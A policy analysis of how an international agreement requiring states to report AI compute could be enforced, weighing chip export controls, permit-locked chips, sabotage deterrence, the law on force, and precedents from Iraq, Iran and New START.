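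Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, seven per cent of the largest site's capacity. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, it could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in three and a half hours and one of 10^27 FLOP in under five months, though Huawei's less mature software would probably make it slower in practice. The controls have left China far behind the United States, but one Chinese site built with Chinese-designed chips could still exceed any of the compute thresholds that reformers have proposed.

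Chinese chips are also improving at running finished models. On 1 December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips, and said that Ascend 950s were already handling large-scale user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* in the state-run Global Times. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* calculates that one such chip generates text at about 30 per cent of the rate of Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell product. Ascend chips compare less well in training, which needs more raw arithmetic. But if they can serve customers, Chinese developers can keep their scarce Nvidia chips for training, so the announcement matters even to an agreement that covers only training runs.

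### Do the controls slow China or build up its industry?

Supporters of the controls point to the computing power China would gain without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would have given China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia and AMD argue that denying China their chips creates a protected market for their Chinese competitors. Both companies have money at stake, but some evidence supports them. When DeepSeek released a model designed for Ascend chips in April 2026, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba rushed to order from Huawei, according to The Standard's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips*.

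Export controls both slow China and help its chip industry grow, but over different periods. Controls on chips gave Huawei customers, while controls on memory and lithography machines have kept it from serving many of them. More orders do not help Huawei obtain high-bandwidth memory that China cannot make. Until about 2030, the case that controls slow China is therefore stronger. Negotiators of an agreement meant to last for decades should expect this leverage to shrink.

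China is shifting to its own chips partly because of American controls and partly because of its own government's policy. Beijing restricted H200 imports after Washington had approved them, because it wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them, mainly because the software is better.

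If others withheld chips from a smaller state that China protects, China might supply replacements. An order equivalent to 50,000 H100s would take about 6 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026. China could spare that for an important partner, but not for many countries while its own companies were short of chips.

### A penalty already in force

China cannot buy the best AI chips whether or not it files reports, so in the earlier model of a state's choice, its automatic loss from chip denial is close to zero. The United States could still tighten the controls, but offering to relax them in return for reports may give it more leverage.

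The H200 was a poor test of such an offer because it was two generations behind Nvidia's best chips, and the United States asked for money and safeguards in return but no information about China's training runs. Beijing's reluctance to accept it suggests that relief has to include something the government wants, not just something its companies want to buy. Blackwell chips might qualify, and HBM might be an even stronger offer because a shortage of it limits all of Huawei's chip production.

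Members cannot recall a chip or a memory stack if China stops reporting a year later, and a lithography machine would add to China's capacity for many years. They could limit the risk by delivering in small instalments, each after a quarter's complete reports. Renting computing to China would be safer. Under the November rule, BIS reviews applications to supply data centres with Chinese customers case by case, so it could approve them while China reported and stop if it didn't. China would gain access to good chips without owning them, and might refuse for that reason.

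Congress could bar presidents from promising China better chips in exchange for reports. In December 2025 six senators from both parties introduced a bill that would require officials, for at least 30 months, to refuse licences for chips stronger than those already permitted.

### Retaliation through minerals

China can answer with restrictions of its own, because it dominates the processing of rare earths and several other minerals used in electronics and weapons. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which observers widely took as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, during the dispute over President Trump's tariffs, and imposed much broader restrictions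 that October.

China's October rare-earth controls came ten days after BIS extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. Within weeks the two presidents met in South Korea. China then suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended the blacklist extension. The deal also covered tariffs, so the American concession on export controls can't be attributed to the rare-earth controls alone.

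China has maintained the threat since then by suspending its bans without repealing them, and in November 2026 it extended the suspensions by only two months. Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reported that the rare-earth suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The one for gallium, germanium and antimony runs until 27 January. China therefore has a penalty it has not yet imposed and can decide every few weeks whether to use it, an option the United States has given up with chips. Members of an AI agreement would need stocks of these minerals, or other suppliers, before they threatened China with anything. A country like Thailand could not retaliate against an embargo in a comparable way.

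### Why the suppliers have to act together

The United States can stop sales of Nvidia chips by itself, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applies its rules to certain products made abroad with American technology. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping sensors and car software to Huawei without the required licences.

American law still did not stop Huawei from producing a substitute. Engineers who took apart its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The United States can deny a country finished chips by itself, but it would need at least four other governments to keep that country from making its own. The Netherlands and Japan would have to withhold chipmaking machines, South Korea memory, and Taiwan fabrication, and each would have to police resale.

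Each of those governments would lose sales and risk Chinese retaliation for an agreement that might mainly benefit other countries. The Netherlands faced such retaliation in 2025. After it took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips, China blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. Carmakers began to run short of chips, and in November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it control.

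A treaty could make joint action easier by settling it in advance. The five governments could agree that they will all suspend export licences on the same day if a deadline is missed, and that they will share the losses. No supplier could then pick up orders that another had refused, and China would have no single government to blame.

### Chips that need a permit

An embargo leaves installed chips running, and offline licensing is an attempt to solve that problem. It would build the penalty into the chip, which would work only with a permit that the owner had to renew. In outline:

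1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and firmware (the built-in program that starts it up) that checks for a permit.
2. The chip produces a random number, which the owner sends to a licensing authority along with the chip's identity.
3. If the country's reports are in order, the authority uses a secret key to sign a permit for a fixed amount of use.
4. The firmware confirms the signature and counts down the use. When it reaches zero, the chip stops or slows down until a new permit arrives.

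The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old permit. Engineers call the method offline because the data centre needs no outside connection, since the owner can bring the permit in on a memory stick.

How long a permit lasts determines how much computing a state could do after it stopped reporting. With 30 days left, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about a quarter of the compute needed for one training run at a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, but enough for more than 250 runs at a threshold of 10^24. Enforcing the lower threshold would require permits that last only hours, and a delay in delivering a new permit could then shut down a bank's chips.

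The idea is more developed in proposals than in practice. Koopmanschap and Barten found it in three of the eight detailed proposals they compared, and they credit the firmware version to Petrie (2024). That design could be added to some existing chips through an update, provided the chips can verify their firmware, block a return to older versions and store data securely. The H100 appears to have all three features. But a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat the check, and a government that refused to report would have that access because the chips would be in its own buildings.

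Companies and legislators are concentrating on the more modest step of tracking where chips are. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang promised the Senate tracking software called Fleet Intelligence, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would in its original form require exported chips to verify their location. Neither measure would make a chip's operation depend on reports from the government of the country where it is located.

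Permits would also miss much of the existing hardware, including the chips already smuggled into China. Some older chips lack the security features, and owners of the rest could decline the update. If a tenth of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's middle estimate, or 66,000 H100-equivalents, ended up in one place, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about six months. New chips with compulsory permits would at least be less attractive to smugglers, because a buyer in hiding would have to keep asking the authority for renewals.

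### Who would hold the keys?

Whoever signs the permits can shut down another country's computing. If the United States held the only signing key, it could withhold permits in a trade dispute, and few governments would buy chips on those terms. If the agreement body held the key, a thief who copied it could issue permits to anyone. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action if the monitoring system can also impose penalties.

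Cryptography allows a group to share a key so that a permit needs a minimum number of signatures, and that minimum determines who has power. If there are five key-holders and all must sign, any one of them can cut a country off. If one signature is enough, a single friendly government can keep granting permits whatever the country hides. If three must sign, it takes three governments to grant a permit and three to withhold one, so no single government, rival or friendly, can decide alone. This three-of-five rule would work like snapback, except that no government would have a veto.

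China objected to remote controls in chips before anyone had built a permit scheme. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and pointed to calls in the United States for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia answered that its chips contained no kill switches and should not have any, since hackers could exploit them. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20.

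Sharing the keys would partly answer this objection, because China could be one of the holders. China would still have to trust firmware written by an American company, and might ask to inspect the code or load its own. Huawei's chips would need permits too, or a country that disliked the terms could buy those instead, though Huawei will have few to sell for the next few years.

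## Could sabotage or military force be used?

Even with embargoes and permits in place, a determined government may still be able to finish a training run on chips it already owns. Two proposals would let other states stop the run by sabotaging the project or destroying the data centre. Both are responses to dangerous AI development, and neither fits a government that has only failed to file a report.

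### Protective Actions in MIRI's draft

Article XII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each party the right to take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing, or is about to develop, superintelligence in breach of the treaty's main prohibitions. The party may hack the project, seize its chips or bomb the site. The target can be a party, a non-party or a state that has withdrawn.

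The article treats force as a last resort. Except in emergencies, a party should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Any attack must be necessary and proportionate. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

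The attacker decides for itself whether the evidence is credible. The treaty's council reviews the attack only afterwards. The council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The version of *Article XII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also require the council to report its review to a conference of all the parties. MIRI argues that states that understood the danger might attack anyway, and that a treaty can give them alternatives to try first.

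A missing report would not normally justify an attack under Article XII, which lists the breaches that can lead to one and omits Article X, the article on inspections and shared information. An undeclared chip cluster breaches Article V, which is on the list, but an attack would also require the cluster to be part of an effort to build superintelligence. Article XI is broader and lets the council recommend Protective Actions after any violation it finds, but the United States and China would both have to agree.

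The example agreement offers even less basis for force because it does not prohibit any training run. An attacker would be destroying a permitted data centre because the state had failed to describe it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to build AI strong enough to dominate them, and that this threat would discourage each of them from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. Attacks would start with covert interference in a training run and could escalate to cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

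Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that AI projects are vulnerable enough to make the threat of sabotage credible, because data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the chip supply chain for months or years. The clearest trigger they name for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime based on threats of sabotage may arise by default, and that the threat alone might lead governments to restrain their own projects.

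MAIM needs no treaty in its simplest form, but its proponents expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections of their rivals.

### What the law permits

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from threatening or using force against another state. The two main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, a right that Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs".

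Governments disagree about whether a state may strike before an attack has begun. The traditional test dates from 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later said that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Some governments accept self-defence against an attack that is imminent in this sense. Others hold to the wording of Article 51 and require an actual attack. In 2002 the United States claimed a wider right to act against threats still developing, but most other governments have not accepted that right.

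Scher and colleagues base Article XII on self-defence and argue that superintelligence could arrive so quickly that states would have to act pre-emptively. The traditional test requires states to show that an attack is about to happen. An unfinished model falls far short of that test, and a missing report falls even further short, because nobody outside the state knows what its chips are doing.

Writing a right to use force into the treaty would not solve the legal problem. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter duties override its duties under any other agreement, and lawyers widely regard the ban on aggression as a rule that no treaty can set aside. A government can consent to foreign forces acting on its territory. Members of the African Union did something similar in 2000, when they gave the organisation a right to intervene in a member state over genocide, war crimes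 or crimes against humanity. Parties to an AI treaty might also consent in advance, but it is doubtful that their consent would still count if they objected at the time of the attack. A state outside the treaty has given no consent, and while other states can promise each other not to retaliate for an attack on it, they cannot give up its rights.

The law is more permissive of sabotage that destroys nothing. Many governments judge whether a cyber operation counts as force by its effects, so one that set servers on fire would probably qualify, while one that only paused a training run probably would not. Pausing the run might still violate the target's sovereignty, but if the target had broken the agreement, an injured state could try to defend a temporary and reversible disruption as a countermeasure. The injured state would usually have to demand compliance first, which would give the target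 time to protect its systems.

### Iraq in 1981 and 1998

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel said it acted in self-defence because Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack and noted that Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections.

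The attack may have increased Iraq's determination to build a bomb. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concludes that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme. The programme relied on enriching uranium, which was slower and harder than making plutonium in a reactor, but within a decade Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Defenders of the attack can point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. But Osirak might not have given it one sooner, since inspectors and French technicians would have been watching the reactor.

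In 1981 Israel destroyed a conspicuous building that foreigners could visit, and Iraq continued its nuclear work where foreigners did not look. International inspectors kept visiting Iraq and checking the nuclear material it declared, but they did not discover the secret programme until Iraq's defeat gave them much wider access.

Iraq also provides the closest precedent for using force against a state that withholds cooperation. After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction and admit UN inspectors. In December 1998 the chief inspector reported that Iraq was not cooperating, and the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days in Operation Desert Fox. Scher and colleagues cite this campaign as a precedent for Protective Actions.

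The bombing was meant to punish Iraq for obstructing inspectors, but it ended inspections for almost four years. The inspectors left just before it began and could not return until November 2002. Western intelligence agencies had much less information in that period, and the American and British governments came to believe, wrongly, that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons. Bad analysis and politics also contributed to this mistake. When the inspectors returned, they found no stockpiles, but the invasion began four months later.

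### The strikes on Iran

The attacks on Iran show more exactly how force affects information, because inspectors had measured the country's uranium shortly beforehand. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, or 98 per cent. A year later it could provide no information on the stock's size, composition or location.

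The missing uranium would be enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. In February 2026, before the second round of attacks, the IAEA and Western governments believed most of it was still intact, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

The attacks also prevented inspectors from visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared on 12 June 2025 and the IAEA had planned to inspect the next day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

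| Date | Event | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel bombs Iran, and the United States joins on 22 June | IAEA stops inspections and withdraws all its inspectors |
| September–November 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree procedures in Cairo | Many undamaged sites, but no damaged ones |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again | IAEA stops inspections again |
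| June and September 2026 | Diplomacy to end the war | Bushehr nuclear power plant only |
| November 2026 | IAEA asks for gradual steps towards a return | No date for wider access |

Inspectors have also lost access to facilities that were not bombed. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the IAEA confirmed that the strikes of June 2025 did not affect 13 of them. Inspectors had returned to many of these by November 2025, according to the IAEA (2025), but in 2026 they have seen only the Bushehr plant.

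The strikes were not the only cause. Iran had ended some of the IAEA's wider inspection rights in February 2021, so the agency could not monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops even before the strikes. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement on 20 November 2025, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution demanding an account of the uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran's foreign minister blamed the resolution, although the agency had reported the week before that Iran had done nothing to carry out the agreement.

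The attacks gave Iran a new justification for refusing inspections. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that the attacks and the continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has since said the agency cannot demand inspections while it refuses to condemn the strikes. He added that Iran had built sites underground because of the threat of attack. A government hiding uranium would also have reason to make these arguments, so they reveal little about Iran's intentions.

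Negotiations have not restored access either. In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspections to resume (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). But on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still accusing Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Days earlier, an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met.

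The strikes seem to have reduced what Iran can do. Grossi said in October that there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). A government that mainly wanted to stop enrichment might think this was worth the loss of inspections, but it would be a very bad trade for an agreement whose purpose is to obtain information.

### What a strike on a data centre would leave behind

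Suppose a country has declared 50,000 AI chips, and another state bombs the data centre that holds 30,000 of them. The bombed country stops reporting and moves the other 20,000. Other states then know only that it has between 20,000 and 50,000 working chips, and no longer know where they are. If the chips were H100s, the 20,000 it moved could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours.

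A strike also has to come before the training run finishes. Unlike uranium, which is heavy and hard to replace, a trained model is a file that its developers can copy to another country. Bombing the data centre afterwards would limit how many copies the government could run but would not remove the model. The data centre might also serve hospitals and banks. MIRI's draft requires attackers to minimise harm to civilians and essential services only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

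### Could the threat of sabotage produce reports?

Even if an attack would end reporting, the threat of one might persuade governments to report. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this reasoning is circular, because a state would have to threaten sabotage to get inspections, but needs inspections to know when its rival has done something that justifies sabotage. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centres or power stations. Abecassis considers such blackmail unprecedented and would distrust any information it produced.

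Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence could begin with spying and develop into agreed inspections. They argue that states will not hurry to build verification systems without a strong reason, and that the danger of mutual sabotage is one. They also compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme. Since they wrote this in September 2025, Iran has become less open to inspectors. Iran is an imperfect test of mutual deterrence, though, because it could not threaten the United States in return.

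Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, also object that a state that gives in and halts its AI project loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue. This objection is weaker when the demand is for reports, because a state that reports can keep its project. Suppose the project is worth 100 to a government, and refusing to report carries a 15 per cent chance of losing it to sabotage. The expected loss from refusing is 15, which is less than the 100 the government would lose by halting but more than the 5 it might lose in secrets exposed by reporting, so it would report.

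That result depends on the government believing its reports will not help an attacker. If it thought declaring its data centres created a 12 per cent chance of losing the project to a later attack, it would expect to lose 17 by reporting and would refuse.

### Triggers, dispersed chips and escalation

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, a missile launch, while AI improves gradually. A rival could keep advancing in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified how damaging a cyberattack on its power grid must be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect recursive AI self-improvement to take months or years to produce superintelligence,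 leaving time to respond, whereas Abecassis thinks it could move too quickly for that.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence, states would threaten to sabotage a rival's dangerous AI projects. MAIM lacks a clear trigger for an attack. A reporting deadline would provide one, since everyone can see whether a report has arrived, but few governments would believe a threat to bomb a data centre over a late report. A threat to stop AI systems from autonomously developing better AI might be credible, but that activity is much harder to detect than a missed deadline.

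Sabotage may also fail. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could spread training across several sites, harden those sites or rebuild after an attack. Developers also save copies of a model during training, so they might lose only the work done since the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to Abecassis. In the war games Abecassis has seen, sabotage slowed both sides' AI projects but stopped neither. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might carry on, but argue that sabotage and the cost of protecting its sites would still slow it down.

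The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate to nuclear war. The 2018 US nuclear posture review suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer to let an American AI project continue rather than attack it. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without their theory, and that graduated threats and regular talks would reduce it. This may be a fair defence of planning for a crisis over superintelligence, but it does not justify creating a crisis because a state has withheld a chip count.

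Wildeford and Delaney also describe how the United States might resist MAIM by hardening its data centres, promising massive retaliation and making it hard for rivals to learn how advanced its AI was. These would be reasonable responses to the threat of sabotage, but the secrecy would work against a reporting agreement, which needs states to disclose information about their AI.

### Protecting the sites that states declare

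An agreement could try to reverse this incentive by banning attacks on declared sites. India and Pakistan signed such a ban for their nuclear facilities in 1988. They exchange lists of the covered sites each January, and have continued to do so despite several military crises. Under a similar clause for AI, declaring a data centre would give it protection that a hidden one lacked.

The promise not to attack would protect sites only if the states that made it kept it. The IAEA's members had resolved that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, but Iran's declared sites were attacked anyway. MIRI's draft reserves the right to attack any site used to develop superintelligence, so it could not include an unconditional promise. The example agreement could include one because it does not prohibit any use of the chips, though a government that later excluded inspectors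 would lose the protection.

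## What works if the state is the United States or China?

The United States and China own more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute. Each can veto any Security Council measure against itself, and each can absorb sanctions or retaliate, as China has done by restricting mineral exports. Penalties that might persuade Malaysia or Brazil to cooperate would therefore have much less effect on either country. Each would report mainly because the other does, and would stop if the other stopped.

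### How New START ended

The closest precedent for a great power withholding agreed data is New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each side sent the other a database of its forces, including the number of warheads at each missile base. Each side also notified the other when a missile or launcher changed status or location. Inspectors could visit a base, choose one missile and count its warheads.

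The United States and Russia suspended New START inspections in 2020 because of Covid. The United States was ready to host Russian inspectors again by June 2022, but in August Russia refused an American inspection, according to the US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). On 21 February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. Before Russia resumed, he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and Britain and France to join arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

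| Date | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Refuses an American inspection | Remains ready to host Russian inspectors |
| 28 February 2023 | Stops sending data and notifications | Regards the suspension as legally invalid |
| March 2023 | Rejects an emergency meeting and misses its data update | Proposes the meeting, then withholds its own update |
| 1 June 2023 | Continues to withhold everything | Withholds notifications and missile test data, and revokes inspectors' visas |
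| September 2025 | Offers to keep to the limits for another year | Gives no formal reply |
| 5 February 2026 | Treaty expires | Treaty expires |

The United States described its steps as lawful countermeasures, told Russia about them in advance, and offered to reverse them if Russia complied. It also kept notifying Russia of missile launches and large exercises under two separate agreements from the 1980s. In May 2023 it published its warhead and launcher totals, a small part of the data it had withheld.

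Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits. President Trump initially called Putin's offer to keep them for another year a good idea, but in January 2026 he said "if it expires, it expires", according to NTI, an American nuclear-risk organisation. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

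Six days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would respect the treaty's limits only as long as the United States did (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). A State Department official said he knew of no such "gentlemen's agreement". In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards new limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

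### What withholding data in return achieved

The American countermeasures did not get Russia to resume its reports. Russia must have expected to lose American data when it stopped sending its own, and it had decided it could manage without them. Its stated demands also concerned Ukraine and European nuclear weapons, issues the United States could not settle by resuming a data exchange.

The numerical limits lasted longer. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed "high confidence" that Russia had not gone far above them in 2024, but said Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Russia had declared 1,549 warheads in its last update, one below the limit. Without declarations or inspections, the United States could not tell whether Russia had since gone slightly over. The US estimate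 came from satellites and other national monitoring, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

Each country's ability to match an increase by the other explains Russia's restraint better than the countermeasures do. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 400 to 500 to its submarines and up to 800 weapons to its bombers. Russia has similar room to expand. If both used all their spare capacity, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, leaving neither with much of an advantage.

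This is only partly encouraging for a compute agreement. When New START's reports stopped, each side could still comply with a limit, and the other could roughly check this by satellite. The example agreement sets no limit, so nothing remains of it if the reports stop. Most changes to nuclear forces are also slow. Loading extra warheads onto the American submarine fleet would take many months, whereas an operator can start an undeclared training run on existing chips within days.

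The end of New START also shows how a dispute about something else can interrupt reporting. China stopped nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. If it withheld its chip declarations for the same reason, a better offer on chips might not help. New START's joint commission could not intervene because it could not meet once Russia refused to attend. So an AI agreement's secretariat should be able to record and publish a missed deadline whether or not both governments attend.

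### When reciprocity holds

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs for a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The winner was "tit for tat", which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Such a strategy works best if the players meet many times, notice cheating quickly and risk little in any one round. It fails if a player can gain so much by cheating once that the later rounds no longer matter.

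To see how these conditions interact, suppose two countries exchange reports every quarter. If both report honestly, the quarter is worth 2 to each country, which is the value of the warning it receives minus the harm from the secrets it gives away. If a country receives honest reports but files false ones, the quarter is worth 3 to it. A quarter without reports is worth nothing. Each government values every quarter 5 per cent less than the one before.

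Honest reporting is then worth 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 in total. A country that lies collects 3 a quarter until the other side notices and stops reporting for good, which happens after *k* quarters. It may also win a lasting prize worth *P*, such as a permanent military advantage. Honesty pays if

40 ≥ 60 × (1 − 0.95^*k*) + *P*

The numbers are invented, but they show how much slow detection matters.

| Time before the other side notices | Gain from lying, without a prize | Largest prize at which honesty still pays |
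|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 | 37 |
| 1 year | 11 | 29 |
| 3 years | 28 | 12 |

A government that expects the AI contest to end soon will care less about future reports. If it values each quarter 20 per cent less than the one before, honest reporting is worth only 10. A prize larger than 7 would then make lying worthwhile, even if the other side noticed within three months.

### Testing the conditions on AI

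Chip declarations suit repeated exchange well because countries could update them every quarter for decades. Reports on the largest training runs suit it less well because those runs are rarer and each matters more. The parties might also expect the exchange to end once one of them built AI strong enough to dominate the other, which would weaken their incentive to report honestly before then.

False reports would probably take longer to detect in China than in the United States, because American companies publish a lot about their data centres and their chips pass through foreign factories. A hidden run of 10^27 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take four months, so it could finish soon after the next quarterly report. If both countries stopped reporting, the United States would probably lose more information than China, so an American threat to withhold data might have little effect.

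The two governments could agree more easily to small steps. They could begin with national chip totals, then add the locations of commercial data centres, and leave announcements of training runs until each had some experience of checking the other. A false or missing report would then do the other side little harm at each stage.

They could also jointly develop verification tools before either depends on them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider verification research one of the more suitable subjects for joint work. There is a good precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods. Two treaties limiting such explosions came into force in 1990, after waiting more than a decade for ratification.

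### Could a short lead be decisive?

The hardest condition to judge is whether cheating could give a country a lasting advantage. Those who think so expect AI to speed up its own development. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead is roughly a threefold advantage. That ratio stays the same if both countries keep that pace, but if the leader used its AI to halve its doubling time, its advantage would grow to about tenfold in another six months. A Lawfare article argues against racing for AI supremacy but accepts that the winner might gain "absolute, unassailable military dominance".

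*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) similarly attributes the race to AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power. A government that believes this has little reason to reciprocate, because losing its rival's future reports would not matter once it had won.

The contrary view is that leads in AI are short and hard to turn into control over another country. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, cites Stanford University's finding that the best American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, after the two countries had traded the lead. History gives this view some support, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. AI could be different because a model can be applied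 to many problems at once, but armies and economies would still need time to make use of it.

Some Americans think their country's lead is much larger. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could therefore slow down alone. If the lead is that large, a hidden Chinese training run is less dangerous to the United States than Washington fears. But China would have more to fear from a hidden American run, and so less reason to trust American reports.

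Nobody can settle this dispute in advance, and whether reciprocity works depends more on what the two governments believe than on which view is correct. If either government believes that one secret project could decide the contest, it will suspect the other of having one. Reciprocity is therefore a reasonable basis for exchanging chip counts and incident reports, where cheating brings little direct advantage, but a weak basis for announcing the most advanced training runs.

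### Rewards for reporting

The two countries could add rewards for reporting. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help their members use nuclear technology and chemistry peacefully, and suggests that an AI agreement could similarly share safe applications. That might attract a country without an AI industry, but the United States and China need little technical help.

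The United States and China could offer each other safety research. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, thinks the United States may currently lead in testing models and building safeguards, while China has four years of experience with compulsory registration and testing. Sharing such work could build a habit of exchange, but withdrawing it would be an awkward penalty. A country cannot take back a finding it has shared, and withholding a new one may leave its rival running a dangerous model that threatens both.

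Access to better chips is a stronger reward for China, and the United States could grant it in stages. For now, Washington is keeping chip access separate from its AI talks with China. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system in September, the talks did not cover export controls. China has no equally obvious reward for the United States, although it could offer steadier supplies of rare earths.

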